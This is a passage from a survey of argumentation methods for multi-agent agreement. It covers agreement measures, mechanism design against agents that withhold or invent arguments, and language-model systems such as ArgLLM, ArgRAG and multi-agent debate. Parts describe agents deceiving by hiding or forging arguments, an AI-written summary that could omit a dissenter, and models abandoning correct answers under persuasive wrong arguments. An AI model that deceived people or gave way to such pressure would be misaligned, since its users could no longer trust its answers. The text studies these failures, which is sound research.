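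Kampik and Nieves also measure how much a value contributes to disagreement, by removing it from everyone's rankings and repeating the calculation. Without durability, minimal agreement rises to 0.75 and median agreement to 1. Removing low cost would have the same effect, because the bursar and the head of computing disagree only about how those two values compare. The measure can be used to locate a dispute, but not to decide which side should give way.

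These measures are less suitable for choosing a position, because they don't require a candidate to be coherent. Applying the same calculation to the governors' five arguments gives the highest mean agreement, 0.67, to a candidate that accepts the dealer's answers on both the batteries and the warranty but leaves out the purchase, which is the same contradiction the majority reached. Kampik and Nieves present their work mainly as a way to assess how closely judgements align and whether they will stay aligned.

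To test this, they generated random graphs for three agents with different values, then added between 1 and 15 arguments. Median agreement changed least and minimal agreement changed most, and all the measures were less stable when the new arguments also became part of the topic. They conclude that acting on partial agreement may be viable, but that there is no guarantee every agent will stay satisfied. The graphs were synthetic, and the agents didn't act strategically.

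### Unanimity inside a negotiating team

Sometimes the members of a group have to agree with each other repeatedly while the group bargains with someone else. Sanchez-Anguix, Julian and colleagues (2016), in *Reaching Unanimous Agreements within Agent-Based Negotiation Teams*, give the example of friends who book a trip through a travel agency. Each friend has a software agent, and a mediator they trust speaks for all of them, so the agency doesn't know it is dealing with a team.

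When the agency makes an offer, the members vote in private, and the mediator accepts only if everyone votes yes. The team builds its own offers one item at a time. The mediator asks each member who cares about an item what value they need to reach their current target, and uses the most demanding answer. Members who are satisfied with the offer so far drop out. If no member cares about an item, the mediator sets it to suit the agency.

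Suppose Ann gives the discount 80% of the weight and hotel quality 20%, while Ben gives them 30% and 70%. Each item runs from 0 to 1, both friends currently want a weighted total of 0.6, and Ben has left the discount to Ann. She asks for a discount of 0.75, which gives her 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so she drops out. Ben has only 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, so he asks for a hotel quality of 0.54, which brings him to 0.6. If Ben had not left the discount to Ann, he would have asked for the maximum discount of 1, and the agency would have been less likely to accept.

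The method works because the members agree on which direction is better for each item. They may disagree about how much a discount matters, but none of them wants to pay more. If one friend wanted a beach and another a city, there would be no "most demanding" answer for the mediator to use. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues consider the assumption natural for teams of buyers, who all want low prices, good quality and quick delivery. A team that meets this assumption can agree unanimously on an offer without anyone giving a reason.

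### Jiminy, a moral council for a machine

Stakeholders in a machine's behaviour often want opposite things, and they can't confer each time it has to act. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes a design for a component that represents them, called *Jiminy* after Pinocchio's adviser. Each stakeholder supplies rules in advance, and Jiminy uses them to build arguments about the case at hand.

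In their example, a smart home detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The family's rules support telling the parents but not the police. The manufacturer's rules protect customers' privacy, and the law requires a call to the police. The teenager's argument that the drug might be medicine fails because the home has observed that it is not.

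The graph has two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against. To choose between them, the program uses a ranking of values that puts legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and health. Under one method, an extension wins if, for each value in the other extension, it contains one that ranks at least as high. The home therefore calls the police. Another method compares the lowest-ranked value in each extension, and the two tie because both include health.

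Liao and colleagues say they don't want to decide by majority or always put the law first. But with this ranking and the first method, an extension that promotes legality ranks above any extension that doesn't, so the law prevails over both the family and the manufacturer. This is hard to call an agreement among the three, because whoever wrote the ranking made the decision.

The later design by Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, has no fixed ranking of stakeholders or values. It tries three methods in order:

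1. It puts the stakeholders' arguments together, in case some of them defeat others and settle the matter.
2. It combines the stakeholders' rules, which can produce arguments that none of them could build alone.
3. If the dilemma remains, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority in this kind of situation.

The second method lets one stakeholder's knowledge complete another's argument. In an example about a smart speaker, one of the manufacturer's rules is that a company registered in Norway does business there, and one of the law's rules is that a company doing business in Norway must comply with European data protection law. Together, these rules produce an argument against another of the manufacturer's rules, which requires the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects a serious threat.

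The design can explain a recommendation by tracing which arguments defeated which. But it can end with several equally justified options, and it depends on stakeholders foreseeing the situations that matter. The third method also needs someone to write its priority rules, though a stakeholder who loses can see which rule decided the case.

### Whether consensus is the right goal

All these methods treat more agreement as better, which can hide a minority. Suppose nine of ten members agree on whether to accept or reject each of four arguments, and the tenth takes the opposite position on every one. Median agreement is 1 and mean agreement is 0.9, while minimal agreement is 0.5. Anyone who saw only the median would think the group was unanimous. A group statement written by AI could create the same impression by leaving out the tenth member's view.

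In principle, a unanimity rule protects a lone dissenter, since nothing passes without that person's vote. But in a meeting of people, it puts all the pressure on the dissenter to give in. Someone who gives in just to end the meeting still counts as agreeing, and the group loses the benefit of differing opinions, which Paglieri wanted designers to preserve.

People can also agree on a conclusion for incompatible reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such agreements *incompletely theorized* and defends them because they let people who differ about principles settle particular cases. Two of the governors, Amir and Beth, can reject the laptops without agreeing whether the batteries or the warranty is the problem. But if the dealer fits new batteries, Amir's only objection disappears and he joins Carl in voting to buy. If the governors recorded only "rejected, two votes to one", nobody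 would have a reason to ask Amir again.

Recording dissent is useful in practice because a list of who accepted which argument, including those on the losing side, shows the group what new information should reopen the decision. It also lets a later reviewer check whether the minority was right. Keeping this record takes little extra work when members have already marked their verdicts on a graph, although they may be less candid if they know others will read them.

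The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in the 1990s that cooperation doesn't require consensus, because people can acquiesce in a decision they think mistaken. Kampik and Nieves make a similar point with the management practice of "disagree and commit", in which colleagues argue until it is time to act and then all carry out the decision. The school only needs Carl to help look for other laptops, and he can still think that these were a bargain.

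This kind of commitment needs a rule about when someone may withdraw. Kampik and Nieves consider a principle under which an agent keeps the arguments it has accepted unless a new argument attacks them. The agents could then reconsider the purchase if the dealer offered new batteries, but not just because their mood changed.

The reply is less convincing when members have to do more than accept a decision. A judge may have to sign the court's reasons, and a doctor may have to give a treatment that he or she thinks will harm the patient. Caminada and Pigozzi's requirement that each member be able to defend the decision suits these cases better, even if it sometimes leaves the group without a decision. People who lose every vote also become less committed, since they gain little by keeping to the next decision.

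## Coping with participants who withhold or misstate arguments

A sound protocol can still produce a bad agreement, because its guarantee covers only what the participants choose to say. Agents in the deliberation protocol described earlier sometimes missed the best option because they had no reason to mention an objection. A participant with something to gain can withhold an objection deliberately or invent an argument.

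### How hiding an argument can win

Suppose the school now wants laptops that pupils will carry between classrooms, so the batteries have to work. Four arguments matter:

- *a*, known to the dealer: The batteries work, because they passed the dealer's test.
- *b*, known to the school: The test is unreliable, because reviewers who bought these laptops received dead batteries.
- *c*, known to the dealer: The reviewers are real customers, because their names match the dealer's order records.
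- *d*, known to the marketplace: The reviews are unreliable, because a rival dealer wrote them.

Here *c* attacks *d*, *d* attacks *b*, and *b* attacks *a*. The dealer wants *a* accepted. Everyone submits their arguments at the same time, and a program works out the grounded extension.

| Dealer reveals | Accepted | What happens to *a* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *c* | *b*, *c* | Falls, because *c* defeats *d* and so saves *b* |
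| *a* only | *a*, *d* | Stands, because *d* defeats *b* |

The dealer does better by hiding *c*. The program makes no mistake, but the school buys laptops that the dealer has good reason to think are faulty. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, uses the same chain, without the laptop example, to show that honesty isn't always the best strategy under grounded semantics.

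### When telling everything is the best strategy

*Mechanism design* is the part of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested participants do what the designer wants. A set of rules is *strategy-proof* if honesty is each participant's best strategy whatever the others do, as in the Vickrey auction described earlier. Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, applied this idea to argument graphs. Their agents want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible, as a politician might. They proved that under grounded semantics, such agents do best by revealing all their arguments if no agent's own arguments attack each other, directly or indirectly.

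An indirect attack is a path with an odd number of attacks. Three attacks lead from *c* to *a*, so the dealer's arguments conflict indirectly. A dealer that only counts its accepted arguments would still be indifferent between hiding and revealing *c*, since it gets one accepted either way. If *b* also attacked a second argument of the dealer's, hiding *c* would get two accepted instead of one. Rahwan and colleagues extended the result to agents that care about a single argument, which they call the *focal* argument. Such an agent has no reason to hide anything if none of its own arguments attacks the focal one, directly or indirectly.

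The condition is demanding because the path can run through other people's arguments. The dealer's two arguments are unrelated until the school cites the reviews and the marketplace blames a rival. Rahwan and colleagues regard a participant in this position as contradicting himself, which seems too harsh, because the dealer can consistently believe that the batteries work and that the reviewers are real customers. People are in the same situation whenever they know of a flaw in someone else's defence of their own position, as well-informed people often do.

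Honesty can still be best when the condition fails. Rahwan and Larson first presented the condition as necessary, but their later chapter, *Argumentation and Game Theory* (Rahwan and Larson, 2009), gives a counterexample. In the laptop sale, the dealer might be able to prove that the reviews concern a different model. That would defeat *b* whatever happened to *d*, so the dealer would lose nothing by revealing *c*.

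These results assume that agents can hide arguments but not invent them. For agents that can also lie, Rahwan and colleagues add the condition that no argument an agent lacks would defend its focal argument, directly or indirectly. The laptop sale fails this condition too, because a forged report that the reviews concern a different model would defend *a*. Most real disputes would also fail it, since somebody can usually think of a false statement that would help.

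Having agents take turns doesn't solve the problem, because of the *revelation principle*, a standard theorem of mechanism design. If any protocol made the full-information result follow from each agent's best strategy, then a protocol in which agents submit all their arguments at once would too. The theorems also assume that everyone agrees which arguments attack which, but Polberg and Hunter's participants often disagreed about this. Grossi and van der Hoek, in *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, study how the argument game for grounded semantics changes when the players are unsure of the attacks.

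Preferred semantics makes honesty harder to guarantee. Pan, Larson and Rahwan show in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* that the results for grounded semantics carry over when the graph has no loops, because the two semantics then agree. With loops, the program may have to choose among several preferred extensions. No fixed rule can always do this without favouring an agent or an argument, for the same reason that no such rule could choose between the dealers in Leeds and Cardiff.

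Choosing an extension at random avoids the favouritism, but an agent can then improve its chances by changing the number of extensions. In one example, an agent wants its argument F accepted and also holds B, which doesn't attack F even indirectly. If the agent reveals both, F is in one of three preferred extensions. If it hides B, F is in one of two, so the chance that F is accepted rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

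Pan and colleagues could guarantee honesty under random choice only if no chain of attacks, in either direction, links an agent's focal argument, the one it cares about, to its other arguments. *Ideal* semantics avoids this restriction. It accepts the largest admissible set contained in every preferred extension, so there is only one result, and the condition for honesty is the same as under grounded semantics. A designer who expects participants to hide arguments therefore has a reason to choose a cautious semantics, although such a semantics can't choose between two equally good plans.

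### Rewarding honesty

A designer can also try to change what agents gain from hiding. Fan and Toni, in *Mechanism Design for Argumentation-based Information-seeking and Inquiry*, do this for the assumption-based dialogues described earlier. In their model, an agent loses a point for each relevant item it withholds and for each item in the dialogue that it doesn't itself hold. They then prove which strategy is best in each type of dialogue:

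- **Information-seeking.** One agent asks about a claim and contributes nothing else. The other discloses every rule and assumption that could help to support the claim, but no objections.
- **Inquiry into whether a claim is acceptable.** Both agents disclose everything relevant, including objections.
- **Inquiry into whether any argument for a claim exists.** Both disclose what could support the claim and leave out objections.

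In the *Twelve Angry Men* example, Juror 9 also knows that the second witness is blond, but doesn't have to say so because it is irrelevant. In information-seeking, if the school asks only whether the batteries work, it will hear every reason to think so and none to doubt it. As the buyer, it should also ask whether they are faulty.

The proofs depend heavily on how agents are scored. An agent that loses points for withholding information will disclose it, but a dealer loses money by disclosing a fault. The results therefore suit cooperative agents, such as jurors or doctors. The scoring is also odd for an inquiry, since an agent loses a point whenever its partner tells it something new.

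In a later paper, *On the Interplay between Games, Argumentation and Dialogues*, Fan and Toni (2016) pay selfish agents to be honest. Their example is a couple planning a dinner party. The husband buys the main course and the wife buys the wine:

| Dinner | Value to husband | Value to wife |
|---|---|---|
| Meat and red wine | 2 | 1 |
| Fish and white wine | 1 | 2 |
| Any other combination | 0 | 0 |

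The husband and wife each know only their own values. The husband claims that meat and red wine is the best dinner for both of them. If the claim survives the dialogue, each receives the value of that dinner. If it fails, each receives an *honesty reward* equal to their second-highest value, which is 1 here. The wife knows the claim is false. If she hides her objection, she gets a dinner worth 1, and if she raises it, she gets a reward of 1, so hiding it gains her nothing. With a reward of 0.5, she would do better to hide it. Fan and Toni prove that honesty is always a best strategy with their reward, and that it stops being one if the reward is any lower.

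The reward is modelled on the Vickrey auction, where the price comes from somebody else's bid, but the reward depends on the agent's own private values. Whoever sets it must already know those values or ask the agent, which could misreport them. Somebody also has to pay the reward every time a claim fails.

### Estimating what the other side knows

In the laptop sale, hiding *c* helps the dealer only if the marketplace blames a rival and the school doesn't know about the order records. Suppose the dealer's agent estimates a 0.8 chance that the marketplace blames a rival and a 0.25 chance that the school knows about the records. If the two are independent, hiding *c* succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Such estimates come from an *opponent model*, an agent's beliefs about what another participant knows, wants or values. An honest agent can use the same model to find an argument that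 answers the other side's real objection.

*Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (Rienstra, Thimm and Oren, 2013) uses recursive models, so an agent can also represent what its opponent thinks the agent knows. One extension adds probabilities, and another adds *virtual arguments*, which the agent presumes exist without knowing what they are. For example, the dealer's agent might suspect that the school has an answer to the test certificate, and choose a safer argument. In the paper's experiments, these extensions improved an agent's performance.

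An agent also needs a way to build the model. Hadjinikolis, Siantos and colleagues, in *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues*, use records of earlier dialogues. If ten customers have cited the bad reviews and six of them went on to cite old serial numbers, the dealer's agent estimates that a new customer who cites the reviews has a 0.6 chance of knowing about the serial numbers. If this customer has also used another argument that leads to the serial numbers half the time, the estimate becomes

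0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8

The number of terms in this formula grows exponentially with the number of links, so Hadjinikolis and colleagues estimate the result by random sampling. In theory, about 385 samples should keep the error within 0.05 with 95% confidence. In their tests on random graphs, the average error fell below 0.1 after 15 samples.

But they also assume that the links are independent, so the agent can quickly calculate the exact probability by multiplying the chances that each link fails and subtracting the result from 1. In the example, this gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and each extra link adds only one multiplication. The tests also measured only how closely sampling matched the model's own probabilities, not whether the model predicts what real opponents know or helps an agent persuade them.

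The method needs many past dialogues, because after the first one every link has a probability of 1. It also assumes that participants believe what they say, so a liar can corrupt the model. Hadjinikolis and colleagues leave trust to future work.

In *Modelling the Persuadee in Asymmetric Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, Hunter considers systems that try to persuade someone to eat better or drink less. Only the system presents arguments. It updates its model of the user during the dialogue and can answer objections it predicts the user has. This one-sided format is convenient when a program can't understand free text, but the user can't raise an objection that the system failed to predict.

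### Defences and their limits

One defence against invented arguments is to require evidence. Rahwan and Larson assume that an outside verifier can check whether a participant could really have a given argument, and that the designer excludes anyone caught inventing one. They compare this to a court that disregards all the evidence of a witness who commits perjury. An argument doesn't have to be correct, but it needs some plausible support. For example, a defendant couldn't explain his absence by claiming that aliens abducted him. A marketplace could require a signed record for each battery test.

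Such checks do little about hiding, which Rahwan and Larson consider almost impossible to detect in practice. A designer can make hiding riskier by asking direct questions. If the dealer must state before the sale whether it knows any reason to doubt the batteries, it can't stay silent about *c*, and a false answer is a lie that somebody may later expose.

The penalty for that lie may have to be large. Suppose the sale would earn the dealer 2,000 euros. If hiding *c* has a 0.6 chance of success, it is worth 1,200 euros on average. If the chance of anybody finding out is one in ten, the penalty must exceed 12,000 euros to make honesty more profitable. That is more than the 8,600 euros the school would pay for forty laptops at 215 euros each.

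A program can penalise contradictions automatically by checking new statements against the commitment store. This catches careless liars but misses consistent lies and arguments that are never stated. The penalty also discourages people from correcting honest mistakes, and it may penalise a language model that contradicts itself only because it changes its answers when challenged. A fairer rule would allow prompt corrections and penalise a contradiction only after somebody has relied on the original statement.

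Reputation penalizes dishonesty over many deals, but it reflects only what buyers discover. The school will soon notice dead batteries, but may never learn that the dealer knew about them. A dealer with a bad record can also return under a new name unless the marketplace checks identities.

Participants can also argue about whether a source is reliable. The claim "this dealer's last six certificates were wrong" undercuts any argument that relies on the dealer's word. Unlike a reputation score, the claim gives a reason that the dealer can answer, for example by showing that it has changed its testing company.

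Accusations are easy to make, so a liar could use one to neutralise an honest witness. If the dealer says that the reviewers are rivals, and the reviewers say that the dealer forges certificates, each accusation attacks the other side's credibility. Under grounded semantics, neither accusation is accepted. An accusation should therefore need evidence too.

### Persuasion and agreement under full information

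Persuading someone means getting them to accept a claim given what they have heard. Caminada and Podlaszewski, in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*, prove that an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when its proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent. That opponent can use only the arguments in the graph, so if the dealer hides *c*, even a maximally sceptical buyer has to accept that the batteries work.

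An agreement passes a stricter test if every participant would still prefer it to no deal after learning everything relevant that any of them knew at the time. The laptop sale fails because the school would have refused to buy. An agreement can pass even when participants keep their price limits secret. Suppose a seller with a minimum of 200 euros accepts 215, then learns that the buyer would have paid 250. The seller may wish it had asked for more, but it still prefers the sale to no sale. The test therefore detects agreements that depend on ignorance, but not unfair prices.

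The test has to cover what people would choose as well as which arguments stand. In Rahwan and Larson's example, Alice prefers the ballet and Brian prefers a soccer match, but both would rather go to either than stay at home. Alice can object to the match that she is too sick to be outdoors, and Brian can object to the ballet that his ex-wife will be there. Neither objection has an answer, so if both raise them, grounded semantics rejects both outings.

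If Alice speaks first, she says that she is sick. Brian then does best to keep quiet about his ex-wife, and they go to the ballet. If Brian speaks first, he mentions his ex-wife and they go to the match. The ballet is rejected in the graph of everything they know, but Alice might still prefer an evening near Brian's ex-wife to one at home. If so, their agreement passes the test. If she would rather have stayed at home, Brian got her agreement by hiding a fact that would have changed her mind.

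Researchers can apply this test in simulations, where they know what every agent knows. They could report both how many dialogues succeed and how many agreements survive full information. Black and Bentley partly did this by scoring each agreed action against the agents' combined knowledge. In a live system, participants could give their private arguments to a trusted mediator, which would report only whether the agreement passes. But a dealer willing to hide *c* from the school could also hide it from the mediator. Auditors with access to the dealer's order records would be more likely to find it, though probably only after the school has paid.

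## Using language models as arguers and negotiators

Most of the agents described so far could argue only from facts and rules that a developer had encoded. The school's agent could object that laptops on desks don't need good batteries only if a developer had written that rule. A language model can produce the objection from a short description of the school, and can interpret the dealer's answer when it is written in ordinary prose.

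Vasileiou and colleagues distinguish three tasks: extracting arguments from text, writing new ones and evaluating the result. Language models now do much of the extracting and writing, but errors at one step can spoil the next. Vasileiou and colleagues cite a test of every step in preparing an argumentative essay, in which models did well on single steps but worse when each step depended on the one before.

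Some designers evaluate the arguments with a separate solver, which applies one of the semantics described earlier. Others have several models debate in prose until they agree or a vote ends the debate.

### A model writes the arguments and a solver evaluates them

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a solver. Their system, ArgLLM, checks whether a claim is true in three steps:

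1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. At depth 2, it also writes an argument for and against each of those.
2. The model estimates how likely each argument is to be valid, and this becomes the argument's base score.
3. A solver combines the scores with DF-QuAD, the numerical method described earlier. If the claim ends above 0.5, the system calls it true.

One of the claims tested was that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. Direct questioning and step-by-step reasoning both gave the answer "false". In ArgLLM, the model Mixtral wrote a supporting argument that the works were once controversial and scored it 0.85. It gave its opposing argument, about the lack of precise historical records, a score of 0.70. The claim's final score was 0.75, so the verdict was "true".

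The two arguments can't account for that result alone. If the claim had started at a neutral 0.5, DF-QuAD would have given

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575

A final strength of 0.75 is consistent with a starting score of about 0.7. The model therefore seems to have rated the claim highly before the arguments had any effect, and the arguments raised that score by only about 0.05.

### One claim from evidence to correction

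*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieved documents as the arguments. Its main example is the claim that drinking coffee improves cognitive performance. The system retrieves five passages, and a language model labels each as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim. The system discards two passages, one about antioxidants and one about Alzheimer's disease. The model then marks which of the remaining passages support or contradict one another.

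Every passage starts at 0.5, and so does the claim. Because the passages affect each other in both directions, the graph contains loops, so the solver adjusts all the strengths a little at a time until they settle. It uses a method called *quadratic energy*, which first calculates the net support for each statement:

net support = strengths of supporters − strengths of attackers

For the claim, this is 0.52 + 0.61 − 0.39 = 0.74. The solver converts it into a pull between 0 and 1:

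pull = 0.74² ÷ (1 + 0.74²) = 0.35

The pull moves the claim 35% of the way from 0.5 to 1, to about 0.68. Zhu and colleagues report 0.67, and the system accepts the claim.

A user who looks up the studies may decide that the first passage rests on poor research and the third on good research. In the example, the user changes their base scores to 0.1 and 0.9:

| Statement | Role | Strength before | Strength after |
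|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine improves attention and reaction time | Supports the claim | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Moderate coffee drinking improves attention | Supports the claim | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Caffeine doesn't improve reaction time | Attacks the claim | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Coffee improves cognitive performance | The claim | 0.67 | 0.46 |

Net support is now −0.30, so the claim falls below 0.5 and the system rejects it. Both changes are necessary, because raising only the third passage would leave the claim at about 0.56, and lowering only the first would leave it at about 0.51.

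*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which describes another system with numerical arguments, calls strengths like 0.46 comparison scores rather than calibrated probabilities, so 0.46 doesn't mean that the claim has a 46% chance of being true. A result this close to the threshold is better treated as undecided. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) includes a third verdict, "uncertain", for this purpose. It also uses the solver's results to train the models that write and score the arguments.

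### What a correction guarantees

In a chat, a user can tell a model that one of its reasons is wrong, but the model may ignore the correction or change something else. A solver responds to corrections more predictably. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim, and raising the score of an opposing argument never strengthens it. In one of their examples, a user noticed a fallacy in an opposing argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the verdict from "false" to the correct answer, "true".

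The guarantee covers only the direction of the change, and doesn't ensure that the change is right. A dealer could raise the score of its own test certificate as easily as the school could lower it. The graph shows exactly how the solver calculated the verdict, but not why the model gave an argument a score of 0.85.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a web application. Users can move a slider to change an argument's score, add arguments, upload PDFs for the model to draw on, or type a comment that the application turns into an argument. They can request up to four supporters and four attackers per argument. The graph is limited to two levels because a deeper one might overload users, but even two levels can produce 72 arguments about one claim. The application handles one yes-or-no question and one user at a time, so two parties to a dispute can't yet correct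 the same graph together.

*GroundWork* (2026) gives experts and a language model a shared argument structure that both can revise as they work through a collection of documents. A study with experts found that similar structures could come from very different reasoning and different divisions of labour between person and model. Vasileiou and colleagues ask whether such systems save time, since checking and correcting a model's arguments may take longer than doing the work alone.

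### Whether the graph makes the answers more accurate

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on 500 claims from each of three sets, half of them true. These are the percentages of correct verdicts at depth 1:

| Claims | Model | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | ArgLLM, neutral start | ArgLLM, model scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
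| Multi-step reasoning | GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| Medical exam questions | GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

ArgLLM did about as well as the simpler methods when the model also scored the claim, and clearly worse when the verdict depended only on the arguments. Freedman and colleagues say the method's advantage is that its verdicts can be explained and corrected with little loss of accuracy, which is a fair summary of these figures.

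*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combined arguments from several models. Three small models each wrote a tree of arguments, a program merged the trees, and GPT-4o mini scored the result. When GPT-4o mini scored only the arguments, accuracy on the same three kinds of claim was at most 72%, 70% and 58%. When it also scored the claims, accuracy rose to 84%, 80% and 73%. GPT-4o mini alone reached 80%, 79% and 76%, so the arguments improved accuracy on the first two sets but reduced it on the medical questions.

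ArgRAG produced larger gains. On claims about public health, GPT-4.1 mini was right 84% of the time without documents, 67% when it simply read ten retrieved passages, and 90% with ArgRAG. Part of the gain may come from discarding irrelevant passages, because ArgRAG prompts the model without passages when no relevant ones remain.

ArgRAG's advantage did not hold with a newer model and different data. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, compared ArgRAG with having DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the same passages directly. With ten passages, ArgRAG scored lower on three sets of claims: 69% against 78%, 62% against 78%, and 80% against 83%. The newer model may cope better with conflicting evidence, but the different data could also explain the reversal.

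Han and colleagues also asked the systems to predict the outcomes of real debates, including online arguments, Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. Over 2,186 questions, the results were:

| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, depth 1, neutral start | 65.7 |
| Direct question | 74.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 75.6 |
| Majority of five answers from the same model | 76.4 |
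| Separate model that scores answer options | 77.0 |
| Han and colleagues' own argument graph, depth 2 | 78.4 |

The comparison puts ArgLLM at a disadvantage because Han and colleagues ran it with a neutral starting score, the weaker of its two versions. Their own method writes arguments from each speaker's point of view and takes the claim's starting score from the separate model. With a neutral starting score, their method fell to 74.8%, about the same as asking the question directly. When the separate model was already confident, the graph corrected 25 of that model's errors and introduced 33 new ones.

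One result does favour the solver. Han and colleagues gave a language model the same arguments, links and scores and asked it to decide. The model was right 75.1% of the time and the solver 78.4%. Once a graph exists, applying a formula to it may work better than asking a model to judge it.

Han and colleagues tried a different design for retrieved evidence, in which the more credible of two contradictory passages attacks the other and grounded semantics determines which passages to accept. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline suggested that it had, but the article beneath it said that vomiting had torn the oesophagus. The model answered "yes" when given only the passages, but "no" when also given their credibility scores and a list of the passages that grounded semantics accepted.

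Such conflicts were uncommon. On the three sets of claims, the solver accepted every passage in 73%, 82% and 94% of cases, leaving no conflict to resolve. Using the graph only when the solver rejected a passage improved on plain reading in all six tests, by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. This supports the earlier advice to add argument only to remove a specific obstacle.

### How well models handle arguments

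The solver depends on a model to identify the arguments, link them correctly and judge their strength. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), in *ArgBench*, tested these skills with 46 tasks from 33 existing data sets. They compared eleven models. GPT-4.1 did best, with an average of 0.633 out of 1 when it first saw four examples of each task:

| Skill | Example of a task | GPT-4.1's score |
|---|---|---|
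| Finding arguments | Does one statement attack or support another? | 0.597 |
| Assessing perspective | Is this argument for or against the proposal? | 0.664 |
| Judging quality | Which of two arguments is better? | 0.477 |
| Analysing reasoning | Which fallacy does this argument commit? | 0.560 |
| Writing arguments | Write a counterargument | 0.865 |

The last score isn't comparable with the other four. It measures how closely a text resembles a reference answer, and every model scored between 0.79 and 0.87 on it. The others are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

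Ajjour and colleagues also paid people to rate counterarguments written by four of the open models. The best model, after training on that task, averaged 3.5 out of 5 for how well it countered the original argument, but only 2.7 for relevance.

Judging the quality of arguments was the hardest skill for the models, and increasing model size improved it least. Scores were low partly because people also disagree about which arguments are good. This matters for systems such as ArgLLM, whose verdicts depend on how well a model scores each argument. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step lowered its score for analysing reasoning from 0.560 to 0.465.

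GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may do considerably better. The ranking of the skills is probably a better guide to their abilities than the scores, but both need retesting.

### Letting the models debate

In the usual form of *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise their own. After a few rounds, the group reports the answer its members agree on or takes a vote. Early experiments found that such groups were more accurate than a single model, but some of the gain may come from having several answers, since a majority vote among them can beat a single answer without any discussion.

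In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of discussion on seven sets of questions and found that voting accounted for most of the gain from multi-agent debate. They also proved, for a simplified model of debate, that discussion doesn't change an agent's expected belief in the right answer. Some agents move towards it and others away, and these movements cancel out on average.

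A small calculation shows why this matters. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right in

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

or 78% of cases. Suppose they talk until they all agree, and each is still right 70% of the time. Then the group is right only 70% of the time, because its members no longer make independent mistakes. The discussion has produced unanimity and removed the benefit of having three opinions.

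Other studies from 2025 reached similar conclusions. In *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, Hangfan Zhang and colleagues tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks. The methods often failed to beat a single model that reasons step by step or answers several times and picks its most common answer, even when the debates used much more computation. Mixing different models in a debate helped. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg and colleagues found that adding agents improved results, but adding rounds of discussion before a vote made them worse.

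Ng and colleagues had two small models argue before GPT-4o mini as judge, with one defending the correct verdict and the other opposing it. They tested twelve line-ups on three sets of claims, and the judge did better after hearing the debate than alone in only 6 of the 36 combinations. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on which model had the correct side. On claims about common misconceptions, the judge was right 82% to 84% of the time when Llama defended the truth against Phi, and 59% to 68% of the time when Phi defended it against Llama.

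These experiments mostly used models from 2024, on questions with known answers where every participant had the same information. Discussion is more useful when each agent knows something the others don't, as in the deliberations that Black and Bentley simulated. When all the agents have the same information about a factual question, a designer should collect independent answers and vote before allowing any discussion.

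### When giving way looks like consensus

A debate can also end in agreement because one model gives up a correct answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had a model write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked a model the same question in a new session. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument and asked again. They avoided phrases such as "I think you're wrong" so that only the argument would put pressure on the model.

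The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each model abandoned. For the second column of figures, the prompt stated that the model had written the argument itself in an earlier session. The third column gives results for the argument that had misled the most models on each question.

| Model | Anonymous argument | "You wrote this" | Most effective argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
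| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8 | 80.4 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3 | 54.3 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4 | 30.4 | 23.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0 | 24.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5 | 20.3 | 28.1 |

Which model was challenged explained 77% of the variation between pairs of models, and which model wrote the argument explained 12%. The three models that held their answers best also wrote the most persuasive wrong arguments. A group that mixes strong and weak models could therefore settle on a strong model's mistake.

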